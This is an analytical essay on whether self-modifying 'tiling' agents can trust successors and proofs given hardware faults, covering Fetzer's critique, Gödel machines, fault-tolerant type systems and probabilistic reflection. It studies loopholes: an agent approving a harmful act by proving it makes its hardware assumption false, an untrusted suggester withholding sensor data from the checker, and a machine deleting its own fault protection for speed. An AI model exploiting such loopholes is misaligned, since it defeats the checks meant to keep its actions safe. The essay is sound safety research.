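In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification rests on a confusion. Deduction can establish the correctness of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not of a program, which is a causal model of that structure. A running program makes a physical machine do things, and people learn how physical machines behave from experience. He concluded that no method of guaranteeing how programs perform can be completely reliable, even in theory. If he is right, A1 cannot prove from A0's code that A0's motors will stay still.

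Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science in which one can find all the consequences of executing a program from its text by pure deduction. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes the same passage in an account of the dispute. In a letter that Barwise printed, the mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation omitted a phrase, since Hoare had written of executing the program "in any given environment". With the phrase restored, the claim reads more like a conditional that requires someone to describe the machine first. Barwise replied that the claim is still ambiguous, because "environment" may mean either the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

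Some of the replies were furious. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter from ten researchers, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because the field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that physical systems allow only relative verification, which, unlike absolute verification, is not conclusive. He also cited cruise missiles that can reprogram themselves in flight. Verifying these programs would require a procedure that establishes their correctness as the missile constructs them, and he invited the ten to ride along and demonstrate it. A tiling agent is supposed to have such a procedure, but it would cover only the program and not the hardware that runs it.

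Barwise also reports calmer replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but thought the difference too small to matter. They argued that denying any relation between the two means denying that physical science is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell held that a correctness proof is evidence that a program will run correctly, and that Fetzer had mistaken this evidence for an explanation of why the program must run correctly.

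Barwise thinks both sides tend to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. A theorem about a model of a computer corresponds to a fact about the computer if the model fits, and usually no one can prove that it does. He considers this normal in applied mathematics, and thinks models of computers are better than most.

This seems to be the right answer to Fetzer. The claim that a machine will bring about ∅ or G if it is faithful is weaker than the claim that it will bring about ∅ or G, and one can prove the weaker claim without knowing whether the machine is faithful. McCarthy similarly distinguishes two kinds of specification for a program that controls airport landings. The first relates the program's outputs to its inputs, for instance by requiring that it clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. One can check this from the program's text.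 The second requires that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and obedient pilots. With a good enough theory of these things, one may be able to prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second. For A1, H is part of the corresponding theory.

A conditional guarantee can be worthless, however. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, refutes in about five lines the claim that verification is impossible. Any program, including one running on real hardware, provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens. This does refute "impossible", but it is also a warning for anyone designing an agent that is allowed to do whatever it can prove acceptable.

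### A criterion that includes H

One can make the premise explicit by writing it into the criterion of action. The criterion below, and everything derived from it, was constructed for this comparison and does not come from a published paper. Let H be the statement that every machine in the line of agents runs its program faithfully and that the other physical premises hold, such as the harmlessness of an idle machine. Let Safe_H(b) be the statement (Does(b) ∧ H) → (∅ ∨ G). An agent may do b only if it has a T-proof of Safe_H(b).

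If one grants the soundness step, this criterion tiles just as the original does.

1. A0's program outputs b only if it has a T-proof of Safe_H(b).
2. Build and H together imply, for every b, Does(b) → □Safe_H(b). A1 proves this from the code, and H supplies the link from program to machine.
3. For every b, □Safe_H(b) → Safe_H(b). This is the soundness step.
4. From steps 2 and 3, Build and H imply, for every b, Does(b) → Safe_H(b). Since H is already among the assumptions, this gives Does(b) → (∅ ∨ G).
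5. Build and H imply that if A0 performs no action, the outcome is ∅.
6. So (Build ∧ H) → (∅ ∨ G), which is the statement that A1 needs in order to build A0.

Step 4 works only because A1 and A0 use the same H. If each agent's premise covered only its immediate successor's machine, A1 would assume that A0's chip is faithful, but A0's proofs would depend on the next agent's chip, about which A1 would have assumed nothing. H therefore has to be a strong assumption, covering every machine the line will ever use, including some that nobody has designed yet.

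### Actions that break the machine

The conditional criterion has a serious defect. If T proves that action b makes H false, then T proves that Does(b) and H cannot both be true. Since a contradiction implies everything, T also proves (Does(b) ∧ H) → (∅ ∨ G). The criterion therefore permits the agent to do b, whatever harm b causes.

The dangerous valve from the earlier example might release steam into the cabinet that houses A0's processor, and A0 might know enough physics to prove that the steam will make the processor err. In that case, A0 can't prove that opening the valve is harmless, but it can prove that opening it makes H false, which is all its criterion requires. A0 could therefore open a valve that a less knowledgeable version would have left shut.

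Building a successor raises the same problem. If a chip miscalculates every time it starts up, A1 can prove that no agent will run faithfully on it. A1 may then install any program on that chip, even a malicious one.

H can also turn out false without the agent doing anything. If H means that no machine in the line ever has a fault, a single flipped bit in an error log refutes it, and from then on every action passes. It would be better for H to cover only future faults that change what an agent does. The derivation still works with this change, because a machine that is faithful from now on is also faithful from any later date.

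Moving H from the criterion to the agent's axioms does not help. T with H as an extra axiom proves Does(b) → (∅ ∨ G) exactly when T alone proves (Does(b) ∧ H) → (∅ ∨ G). An agent that assumes H as an axiom therefore approves the same actions, including the one that lets the steam in, though the defect is easier to see when H is explicit in the criterion.

The seL4 theorem has the same conditional form but does not raise this problem. A person decides whether a given computer meets the conditions, and the kernel does not search for actions that come with a proof of safety, as a tiling agent does. The agent's untrusted component Σ can suggest any proof, and a proof that an action wrecks the processor may be much shorter than a proof that an action achieves G.

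An agent that never relies on a contradiction can still go wrong. Suppose A0 can run its processor far above its rated speed. This is very likely to cause a fault, but if no fault occurs, A0 will provably reach G sooner. A0 can prove Safe_H for this action because the criterion covers only the case without a fault, no matter how likely the action makes one.

### Leaving out what the agent can affect

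One repair is to replace H with a premise E that covers only conditions the agent cannot affect. E might include the laws of physics and the amount of cosmic radiation that reaches the Earth. It could not include the state of the cabinet, because opening the valve changes that. To open the valve, A0 would now have to prove that the outcome is ∅ or G even with steam in the cabinet, and it has no such proof.

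seL4 shows how this works in practice. Some devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, and such a device could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that these devices are absent or well behaved. The software that drives them can make this assumption false, so seL4 requires a separate verification of each such driver before the proof carries over. On some architectures, a driver that writes to a read-only hardware register can halt the system, and the developers require that a verified component check such accesses if the driver is not verified itself. What might have been an assumption about the machine becomes something to prove about the software.

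For a tiling agent, this means that most of H must be proved instead of assumed. The successor's chip, its cooling and the copying of its program all depend on what the parent does, so E cannot cover them. A1 must prove a new lemma, that Build and E together imply that A0 runs faithfully. The rest of the argument is then the same, except that E replaces H. But A1 can prove the lemma only if E is strong enough to rule out every fault, and it is hard to find such an E that is also true and outside the agent's control. "No particle will ever flip a bit in this memory" might be strong enough, but it depends partly on shielding, which the agent can control, and it may well be false on a real machine.

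A successor may also be able to affect more than its parent can. A1 might be unable to affect the power grid, while A0, being more capable, can. E therefore has to be something that no agent in the line can affect, and A1 cannot foresee what those agents will be able to do.

Another option is to keep H and have the agent reject any action that provably makes H false. A0 could search for such a proof for a fixed time and go ahead if it found none. This would stop A0 from opening the valve if the proof is short, but A1 could never prove in general that the search misses nothing, because it would have to prove that certain statements have no proof in T. If T is consistent, T cannot prove this of any statement. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so such a proof would amount to a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

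### Bounding the chance that H fails

The other repair keeps H and adds a limit on the probability of a fault. Let q be the probability that a fault occurs at any time in the period H covers, given that the agent does b. The agent may do b only if it has a T-proof of Safe_H(b) and q is at most a fixed limit c, say one in 10,000. If H holds, the proof guarantees ∅ or G. Any other outcome requires H to fail, so the probability of such an outcome is at most q, and hence at most c.

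This limit on q blocks all the bad cases so far. Opening the valve makes q equal to 1, and so does installing a program on a chip that always miscalculates. Running the processor too fast makes q large. The limit is also cautious, because it counts every failure of H as a disaster, even though many faults would only make A0 reject a valid proof and do nothing.

The conditional criterion tiled because A1 and A0 could use exactly the same rule, but the repair makes that difficult. If A0 has the same limit c for each action, ten actions could bring the total risk to almost 10c, when A1's own limit for building A0 is c. A1 would have to give A0 a lower limit, or set one limit for the whole line of successors. How low the limits must be depends on how faults add up over the generations.

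Dividing the work between Σ and the trusted checker Δ also becomes less useful, as it did with the coin bet. If Σ has a thermometer reading that shows the processor is overheating, it can withhold the reading from Δ, and Δ will then calculate q for a cool processor. To prevent this, A1 would have to wire the relevant sensors directly to Δ and verify that Σ cannot interfere.

A limit on q seems the more useful of the two repairs because it applies to hardware that is good but not perfect. It brings back the probabilistic program execution that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid, but confines it to one number, and the proof about the program does not have to change.

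### Testing the machine

The value of q has to come from experience, and for a new machine this means testing. Intel's engineers gave up most simulated testing of the part of the Core i7 that they had verified, but Intel still tested the finished chips. Kaivola and colleagues describe tests on silicon as the ultimate reality check, because engineers cannot always model every electrical and physical effect in advance. Such tests are also much faster than simulation. A simulation of the whole chip typically ran at two or three cycles per second, while the chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm did before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on one processor.

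Testing can take the place of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent from 2025, runs each rewritten version of itself on programming benchmarks instead of trying to prove that the change is an improvement. A benchmark run tests the program, the compiler and the chip together, so the result may reflect a loose wire or a core that miscalculates during the run, without anyone having to state assumptions about the hardware first.

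However, tests only sample what a machine can do. Kaivola and colleagues note that a single instruction combining two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Even if the Core i7 could try a new pair on every cycle, trying them all would take more than 10³¹ years. A proof can establish that a program has no bugs of a given kind, whereas testing, according to seL4, can only show that bugs are present.

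Rare faults are hard to find for the same reason. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, a machine still has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand test runs without one, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. That chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 runs. For a fault that occurs once in a million runs, reaching 5% takes about three million runs, which A1 would have to repeat for each new kind of chip. The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. A core that always gets one particular multiplication wrong will pass any number of tests that leave that multiplication out.

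A1 can reduce the work by testing the hardware and proving the program correct. The proof covers every input, so the tests only have to measure how often the chip departs from its specification. A1 should not check the results against its own processor if A0's has the same design, because if both processors get the same multiplication wrong, their answers will match and A1 will record a pass.

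## Whether faults belong in the agent's own model

With a limit on q, the agent still reasons about its goal as if its machine were perfect, and accounts for the hardware only by checking a number at the end. The alternative is to describe hardware faults in the model the agent uses for everything else and work out what each fault would lead to. A design for a self-rewriting program from ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper already has a place for such a description.

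### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine lives for T steps. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), and Env(t) is the state of its environment. A fixed function F determines how the memory changes:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

The environment may behave randomly, but F does not. The machine's utility, u, is the total reward it can expect between the present step and step T. Its initial software has two parts, an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher. The searcher works from a list of axioms, which fall into several groups:

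- Hardware axioms describe how the memory changes from one step to the next. In one example, a number that marks the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless it has reached its maximum or the program calls for a jump.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including the program's own code.
- Environment axioms restrict how the inputs may depend on what the machine does. They might state that the inputs follow some unknown probability distribution from a given set M.
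- Reward and utility axioms define the cost of each instruction, the value of each input, and u itself.

The usual axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the list. The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs that build them, and it gives more time to programs with higher prior probability. In phase i, it runs each program whose probability P is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱP steps. A program with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 in phase 10.

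A program of this kind can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that copies an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference. Schmidhuber points out that this makes it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem, so checking a proof is trivial. It also means that if faulty hardware misapplies a rule, no separate program like Δ checks the line afterwards.

The searcher's aim is a proof of a "target theorem" about a candidate rewrite. A single bit, the switchbit, decides whether the machine runs the candidate (1) or goes on searching (0). For some step t₁ in the near future, the target theorem is:

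u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Continuing the search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side already accounts for every later candidate. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite with such a proof is globally optimal relative to the utility function and the axioms, provided the axioms are consistent.

Axioms about a physical machine can be consistent and still be false. For example, an axiom may state that a memory cell keeps its value until the program writes to it. This is consistent with the other axioms even if the cell sits next to a radioactive source that can flip its value. The rewrite is then optimal for the machine that the axioms describe, which may differ from the actual machine.

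### A flipped bit contradicts the axioms

The Gödel machine's instruction state2theorem reads a stretch of memory and adds the result to the current proof as a theorem with a time label, so the machine does not have to derive every fact about its memory from the axioms. Schmidhuber justifies this by saying that the computation so far has already shown the theorem to be true. He takes precautions for parts of memory that change while the instruction reads them, but these cover the machine's normal operation and not its faults.

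Here a single fault can do great damage. (The example is invented, and the analysis is not from the paper.) Suppose that bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 at step 1 and that the program never writes to them. The machine can prove from the hardware axioms that they are still 010 at step 1,000. But at step 500 a particle flips the last of them, so when the machine reads the bits with state2theorem at step 1,000, it obtains the theorem that they are 011.

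The machine can now prove a contradiction, and therefore every target theorem, including one for whatever bits are currently stored as the candidate rewrite. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine transfers control to those bits. This can happen even if every inference after the fault is correct. In the Gödel machine, the fault can strike any data whose value the axioms fix in advance, whereas in the valve example it had to strike an axiom, the checker or the motor line.

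### Probability for the hardware

In section 6.3 of his paper, Schmidhuber extends the design to hardware that behaves randomly. The axioms give a probability for each possible next state instead of specifying a single one, and the expected value in u covers the hardware's behavior as well as the environment's. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach, since any physical hardware is "error-prone".

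The contradiction disappears if the axioms allow a tiny chance, at each step, that a bit flips without being written to. The machine can then prove only that bits 7 to 9 are very probably 010 at step 1,000, so it can treat a surprising reading of 011 as evidence of a fault. Schmidhuber himself makes the general point that a prediction with a probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that fails to match it.

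He adds that the mechanism for verifying proofs must allow for the fact that no theorem is certain. This conflates two kinds of uncertainty. A statement such as "this bit survives the day with probability 0.999" is about an uncertain event, but it can follow from the axioms with complete certainty. The machine may also make a mistake while checking the derivation, which makes the proof itself uncertain. If it has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake on each line, it has about a 0.1% chance of making at least one while checking a million-line proof. Section 6.3, which is two short paragraphs long, gives no rule for combining the two kinds of uncertainty.

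A machine that tries to calculate this second uncertainty uses the same processor, which may err again. The regress is limited because the machine performs a finite number of checks before it acts. The overall chance that it acts wrongly is a physical property of the machine, and its designers can estimate it from outside.

### The agent's own transistors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a more philosophical reason for modelling faults. Their naturalistic principle is that an agent should treat its own transistors as it treats any other object. Heat and radiation affect a chip the same way whether it runs the agent's thoughts or a washing machine. An agent that has learned how steam damages circuits has no good reason to exempt its own.

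This is in tension with their proposal to treat the processor's steps as certain and everything outside the processor as uncertain. One can reconcile the two by having the agent infer from evidence that the processor is almost certainly reliable. The agent could then be almost sure that a good chip will work correctly on an ordinary day, and stop being sure once it learns that the cabinet is full of steam. If it instead assumes the processor is reliable whatever the evidence, it will keep relying on the chip even then.

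The principle does not specify how detailed an agent's model should be. A processor with billions of transistors cannot simulate each of them while doing its normal work at full speed. The agent needs a simpler description, such as one in which registers (which hold the numbers a processor is working on) sometimes change value because of a fault. Someone has to choose that description, and the agent will treat whatever it leaves out as impossible.

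An agent that learns the description from experience still depends on its hardware. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard observes that an agent that learns from observations already assumes that its memory is reliable. If an agent estimates q by counting the faults in an error log, and the part of memory holding the log always reads as zero, it will find no faults and conclude that the machine is very reliable. A second log on a separate device helps. If each log independently loses one record in a thousand, both lose the same record only once in a million. But the agent has to assume that the losses are independent, or learn this from further records.

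Hibbard also suggests that designers estimate the probability of failure and minimise it, because the ethical properties of AI systems are so hard to prove. This approach is attractive for hardware, since engineers already describe chips by their failure rates. It requires the agent to compare a small chance of great harm with a large chance of modest benefit, which the agent would never have to do under a criterion that demands certainty.

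### A bet on a register

A footnote in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper supplies payoffs for a simple case. An agent gains $20 if it sets certain registers correctly, gets nothing if it leaves them alone, and loses $1,000 if it sets them wrongly. (The calculations below start from these payoffs and do not come from the paper.) Let q be the probability that a fault makes the agent set the registers wrongly when it tries to set them correctly. The expected value of trying is:

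20(1 − q) − 1000q = 20 − 1020q

An agent that must prove it will end up with more than $10 can accept the job only if q is zero. It rejects the job even if q is one in a trillion, although faults would then reduce the expected value by only about a billionth of a dollar. An agent that only needs an expected value above $10 accepts whenever q is below 10/1020, or about 0.98%. If it only has to expect more than it would get by leaving the registers alone, q can be as high as about 1.96%.

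A fixed limit on the fault probability q, like the limit c in the previous section, does not account for how much a fault would cost. If a wrong setting lost only $100, the job's expected value in dollars would be 20 − 120q, which is still $14 when q is 5%. With the original payoffs, the expected value at the same q is −$31.

The calculation also accounts for actions that break the machine, which the conditional criterion approved, because an agent with faults in its model also counts the cases in which H is false. If opening the steam valve makes a wrong setting certain, opening it and then setting the registers has an expected value of minus $1,000.

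Leaving the registers alone may also be risky. If a stray particle can change them to a wrong value with probability r while the agent does nothing, the default is worth −1000r instead of zero. When r equals q, trying beats doing nothing for every q below 1, because the agent runs the same risk either way. A model of faults that covers only the agent's actions would make doing nothing look safer than it is.

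Modelling faults also gives the agent a reason to guard against them. Suppose q is 2% and the agent can add a check that catches 95% of faults, and it leaves the registers alone whenever the check catches one. The job's expected value is −$0.40 without the check and 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 0.05 × 1000 = $18.60 with it. Since the agent would otherwise leave the registers alone and get nothing, it should be willing to pay up to $18.60 for the check. An agent that assumes H will pay nothing, since its model includes no faults to catch.

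### Proofs about programs on faulty hardware

An agent that models faults needs a way to derive what they do to a program. Computer scientists have built formal systems for this, and one of them, described in *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (Perry, Mackey and colleagues, 2007), requires no probabilities. It covers transient faults, which corrupt a value without permanently damaging the chip. The paper cites press reports that such faults crashed Sun computers at America Online and eBay in 2000. Engineers had many techniques for tolerating transient faults, but Perry and colleagues knew of no rigorous proof that any published technique worked.

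Their language runs every computation twice, and they call the two copies green and blue. The machine writes a result to an output device only if both copies agree on it. To write the number 5 to address 256, a program does the following:

1. Green puts 5 in register 1.
2. Green puts 256 in register 2.
3. Green places the pair "address 256, value 5" in a queue.
4. Blue puts 5 in register 3.
5. Blue puts 256 in register 4.
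6. Blue's store instruction compares registers 3 and 4 with the pair in the queue. If they match, the machine writes the value. If they don't, it signals a fault.

The possible faults are explicit rules about how the machine may change. Let R be the contents of the registers, C the stored code, M the data memory, Q the queue and ir the current instruction. If register a holds the number n in colour c, the rule for a register fault allows the step:

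(R, C, M, Q, ir) →₁ (R[a ↦ c n′], C, M, Q, ir)

The register may suddenly change to any other number n′, while everything else stays the same. The small 1 means that the step counts as one fault, and a run may contain at most one. Similar rules allow a fault in the queue.

A type checker then examines the program's text and verifies, among other things, that each value, green or blue, depends only on values of its own color, so a single fault can never corrupt both copies. Perry and colleagues prove that if a program passes, no single fault allowed by their rules can make the output device read a corrupt value. A parent could use such a checker in its inspection. According to the dissertation *Reasoning about Software in the Presence of Transient Faults*, which develops the method into a family of three type systems, it is enough to check the compiler's output.

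In the successor proof, this would replace H with a weaker premise, though applying it to tiling agents is an extrapolation from these results. If the output device is a motor, A1 can prove that A0's motor receives the right commands as long as A0's processor suffers at most one register or queue fault. When the machine detects a fault it can stop, and the default covers a successor that has stopped. The method also protects against faults between A0's check of a proof and the command to the motor. Perry and colleagues think software alone cannot do this, because a fault can always strike after the last check and before the command, so they add the queue to the hardware. They leave it to the chip's designers to handle a fault inside the blue store instruction, between its comparison and its write.

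In one of their examples, a compiler removes repeated calculations, as compilers commonly do. In the program above, this optimisation deletes steps 4 and 5 and lets blue's store instruction use registers 1 and 2. The shorter program does exactly the same thing as long as the hardware has no faults. But if a fault changes register 1 just after step 1, green and blue get the same wrong number, so the comparison succeeds and the machine writes it. A Gödel machine whose hardware axioms rule out faults could prove that the shorter program gives the same output sooner. If time counts in its utility function, it would have a reason to remove its own protection. In simulations by Perry and colleagues, programs took 34% longer to run with this kind of protection.

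The assumption that a run has at most one fault holds only with some probability. If faults strike at random, averaging one per thousand runs, the chance of two or more in the same run is about one in two million. Even then, a bad value would pass the comparison only if both copies went wrong in the same way. This estimate covers only transient faults. If a core always gets one multiplication wrong, the green and blue copies get the same wrong product, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The method also assumes that stored code and data are protected, because error-correcting codes can protect memory efficiently, so its guarantee doesn't cover the flipped bit in A0's stored axioms.

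Rely, a programming language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead attaches probabilities to faults. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) defines a program's reliability as the probability that it produces the correct result. The three researchers argue that catching every silent error takes a lot of resources and that some programs, such as those that process video, don't need it. A developer specifies how reliable each value that a function returns must be, and the analysis uses a description of the hardware components' reliability to verify that the program meets this requirement (*Quantitative Reliability of Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, project page). Carbin and colleagues applied the analysis to six computations. MIRI published an interview with Carbin about this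 work, *Michael Carbin on integrity properties in approximate computing* (Muehlhauser, 2014).

The register example shows how an agent could use such an analysis, with invented numbers and simpler arithmetic than a real program would need. Suppose each operation on a chip is correct with probability at least 0.999999, independently of the others, and that setting the registers takes 1,000 operations. The probability that all of them are correct is at least 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. So q is at most 0.1% and the expected value is at least about $18.98, which meets the criterion of more than $10. The same argument would show that the criterion is met for programs of up to about 9,850 operations.

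A1 might also use the two methods for different parts of A0. The untrusted component Σ, which suggests proofs, could run on cheap, error-prone hardware, since Δ rejects bad suggestions. The doubled computation would protect Δ and the motor commands, where a wrong value does harm.

### When the fault model is wrong

A valid proof from a wrong fault model can have a false conclusion. Suppose the chip in the register example runs hot, so each operation fails with probability 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. The chance of an error in 1,000 operations rises to about 9.5%, and the job is now worth about minus $77. Every step in the agent's proof that the job was worth at least $18.98 is still valid, but the proof's premise about the chip is no longer true.

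The agent can include its doubts about the chip in its model. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the chip is running hot, its overall q is about 0.19%, and the job is still worth about $18. At a 10% chance, q rises to just over 1% and the expected value falls to about $9.40, so the agent turns the job down or looks for a way to measure the chip's temperature. Schmidhuber treats the environment similarly, with a machine that knows only that the true probability distribution belongs to the set M. For hardware, this approach works only if the set of fault models contains one close to the truth. If every model in the set has independent faults, the agent can never conclude that two components fail together because they share a power supply.

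An error in the fault model is also hard for the agent to notice. When operations fail more often than the agent expects, some of the failures affect the calculations that would reveal the error. Outside tests, such as those Intel runs on finished chips, don't depend on the agent's own processor.

### The soundness step remains

Assigning probabilities to hardware faults does not remove the Löbian obstacle. Let φ be the statement "with faults included, the expected value of action b is more than $10", and suppose that A0 is designed to act only if it has proved φ in T. A1, which also reasons in T, can perhaps prove that the probability of A0 acting without such a proof is at most q. For the cases in which A0 does have a proof, A1 still needs □φ → φ. Löb's theorem also applies to statements about probability, so whatever the value of q, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.

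The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty, although it compares expected utilities throughout. Schmidhuber maintains that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows the rewrite to be good for all the later rewrites that it affects. The trouble is to find such a proof when the new program will itself act on proofs that nobody has seen yet. He suggests, for example, that it may be easy to prove the value of making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher also arrives at its next rewrite sooner, which is an advantage only if the rewrites it accepts are good ones. The machine knows that they will be provably good. To conclude that they will be good, it needs the soundness schema for its own axioms. (This argument applies the Löbian obstacle to his example and does not come from his paper.)

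By Schmidhuber's account, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, so it leaves its code unchanged if it cannot prove that the speed-up is worthwhile. It could have a perfect model of its hardware, including the failure rate of each register, and still fail to make itself faster.

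## Whether probabilistic self-trust leaves room for faults

A parent that acts only on proofs cannot trust its successor's proofs, however carefully it models the hardware. But a parent that reasons with probabilities only has to think that its successor's beliefs are probably true. A machine that occasionally miscalculates is also only probably right, so reasoning with probabilities might deal with both self-reference and hardware faults, a hope Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise in section 4.3 of their paper.

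### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

The idea starts from a result that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote up after a workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is false", which would be true exactly if it were false. Christiano and colleagues replace truth with probability.

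Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to the statement φ. The system's language has its own symbol for this number, written P('φ'), so the system can also assign probabilities to statements about its probabilities. The reflection principle connects the two. For all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if the system gives rain a probability of 0.62, it is certain that its probability for rain lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The principle does not require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

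This small gap avoids the paradox. Let W be the sentence "the system assigns W a probability of less than 30%".

1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that it is below 0.3. But that is what W means, so the system is certain of W, and P(W) is 1 after all.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. The system is then certain of this too, so it is certain that W is false, and P(W) is 0.
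3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P('W') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any other interval around 0.3. It gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that P('W') is slightly below 0.3, since this is W itself, and 0.7 to the claim that P('W') is 0.3 or slightly more.

If the principle also held with ≤ in place of <, a and b could both be 0.3. The system would then be certain that its probability for W is exactly 0.3 and therefore that W is false, which would make P(W) zero rather than 0.3. For the same reason, although the system is certain that P('W') is within 0.01 of 0.3, within 0.001, and so on for each positive number, it cannot be certain of the single statement that P('W') is within every positive distance of 0.3. That statement would imply that P('W') is exactly 0.3.

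Christiano and colleagues prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle. For each candidate assignment, they consider the set of coherent assignments that are certain of the right facts about that candidate. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one candidate belongs to its own set. The proof gives no way to compute this assignment, so an agent could not run it.

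### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They hope this will allow much simpler tiling results than are possible for agents that reason by proof.

Armstrong replaces "the system proves φ" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 90%". Any other threshold above zero would do. If Löb's theorem carried over, a system that could prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" would also prove φ. A contradiction, ⊥, provides a counterexample:

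1. The system proves ¬⊥, so it can also prove that it gives ¬⊥ a probability above 95%.
2. It knows that its probabilities for a statement and for the negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it gives ⊥ a probability below 5%.
3. So the claim "I give ⊥ a probability of at least 90%" is provably false.
4. A false claim implies anything, so the system proves "if I give ⊥ a probability of at least 90%, then ⊥ is true".

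If Löb's theorem held, the system would now prove ⊥, so the theorem fails for any consistent system of this kind. Step 2 has no counterpart in ordinary provability, because a theory such as T cannot prove that a statement and its negation are never both provable. That would amount to proving its own consistency.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the third Löb condition, □A → □□A. If A has a probability of exactly 90%, the system may be certain only of a slightly lower bound, such as 89.99%. Let L mean "if my probability is at least 90%, then φ", and allow a margin of one percentage point. The proof then shows that φ follows if L's probability is at least 91%. To prove L, it would also have to cover probabilities between 90% and 91%. A smaller margin narrows this gap, but Armstrong shows that no coherent system can eliminate the margin.

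*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that losing Löb's theorem removes the Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust, but some results about cooperation between agents do not carry over directly because they depended on the theorem.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead keeps belief all-or-nothing and relaxes the axioms for belief. KD45, the standard logic of belief, needs this change because one of its axioms implies that the agent never believes a contradiction (⊥), and by Löb's theorem an agent that believes this about itself also believes ⊥. Because belief in the relaxed logics still has no degrees, an agent can't use them to express a one-in-a-billion chance that one of its stored beliefs is corrupt.

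Armstrong's observation removes an objection to self-trust but does not show that self-trust is justified. A parent still has to establish that the statements its successor finds probable are about as likely to be true as the successor thinks.

### The argument from noise

A parent that relies on the reflection principle can trust its successor only approximately, because the principle leaves a small gap. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think this should be good enough. They reason that "multiple transistor errors" are always possible, so an agent's trust has to allow for tiny errors anyway, and an even smaller error from self-reference should not matter. They had no working tiling proof based on this approximate trust.

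As a requirement on future proofs, the argument is reasonable. Consider a bet that pays $1,000 or nothing. An error of ε in the probability of winning changes the bet's expected value by $1,000 × ε. A fault that occurs with probability q, and may turn a win into a loss, changes it by at most $1,000 × q. A proof that allowed expected values to be off by $1 could therefore accept either error if it were at most one in a thousand. So a tiling proof that had enough tolerance for real hardware would probably have enough for self-reference as well. (This analysis of the argument, including the examples, is not in the paper.)

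A proof that tolerates the reflection principle's imprecision may not tolerate hardware faults. That imprecision is smaller than any positive number, whereas the fault probability q is fixed for a particular chip under particular conditions. Suppose a tiling proof requires an error below one in a million for the first successor and below one in a billion for the second. The reflection principle's imprecision is small enough for both, but a chip with a fault probability of one in ten million meets only the first requirement.

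Reflective imprecision is an error in what an agent knows about its own probabilities, and it exists even on a perfect machine. A hardware fault changes what the machine does, but it may not affect how well the agent's program describes those probabilities.

Suppose A0 may open the valve only if it calculates that the probability of harm is at most 0.001. Reflective imprecision matters only if the calculated probability is almost exactly 0.001. A0 then can't be certain which side of the limit the probability is on, but a mistake would barely change the risk. A hardware fault can cause a much larger error. If the probability of harm is 0.5, the machine might store it as the binary fraction 0.1000, and one flipped bit would turn this into 0.0000 and lead A0 to open the valve.

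Reflective imprecision is always present and always tiny, while a hardware fault is rare but can cause an error as large as the machine's range of numbers allows. Tolerating the imprecision does not amount to modelling faults, because the reflection principle does not refer to the chip. A system's design can satisfy the principle perfectly even if the chip it runs on fails every hour.

### A suggester that picks the losing bets

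Probability also breaks the old successor proof for a reason unrelated to hardware. Section 7 of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper illustrates this with the earlier coin bet. (The paper gives the bet's average value as $25, but half of $50 for heads plus half of $10 for tails is $30.) If Σ suggests the bet only when it has seen tails, Δ approves it and A0 receives $10 every time.

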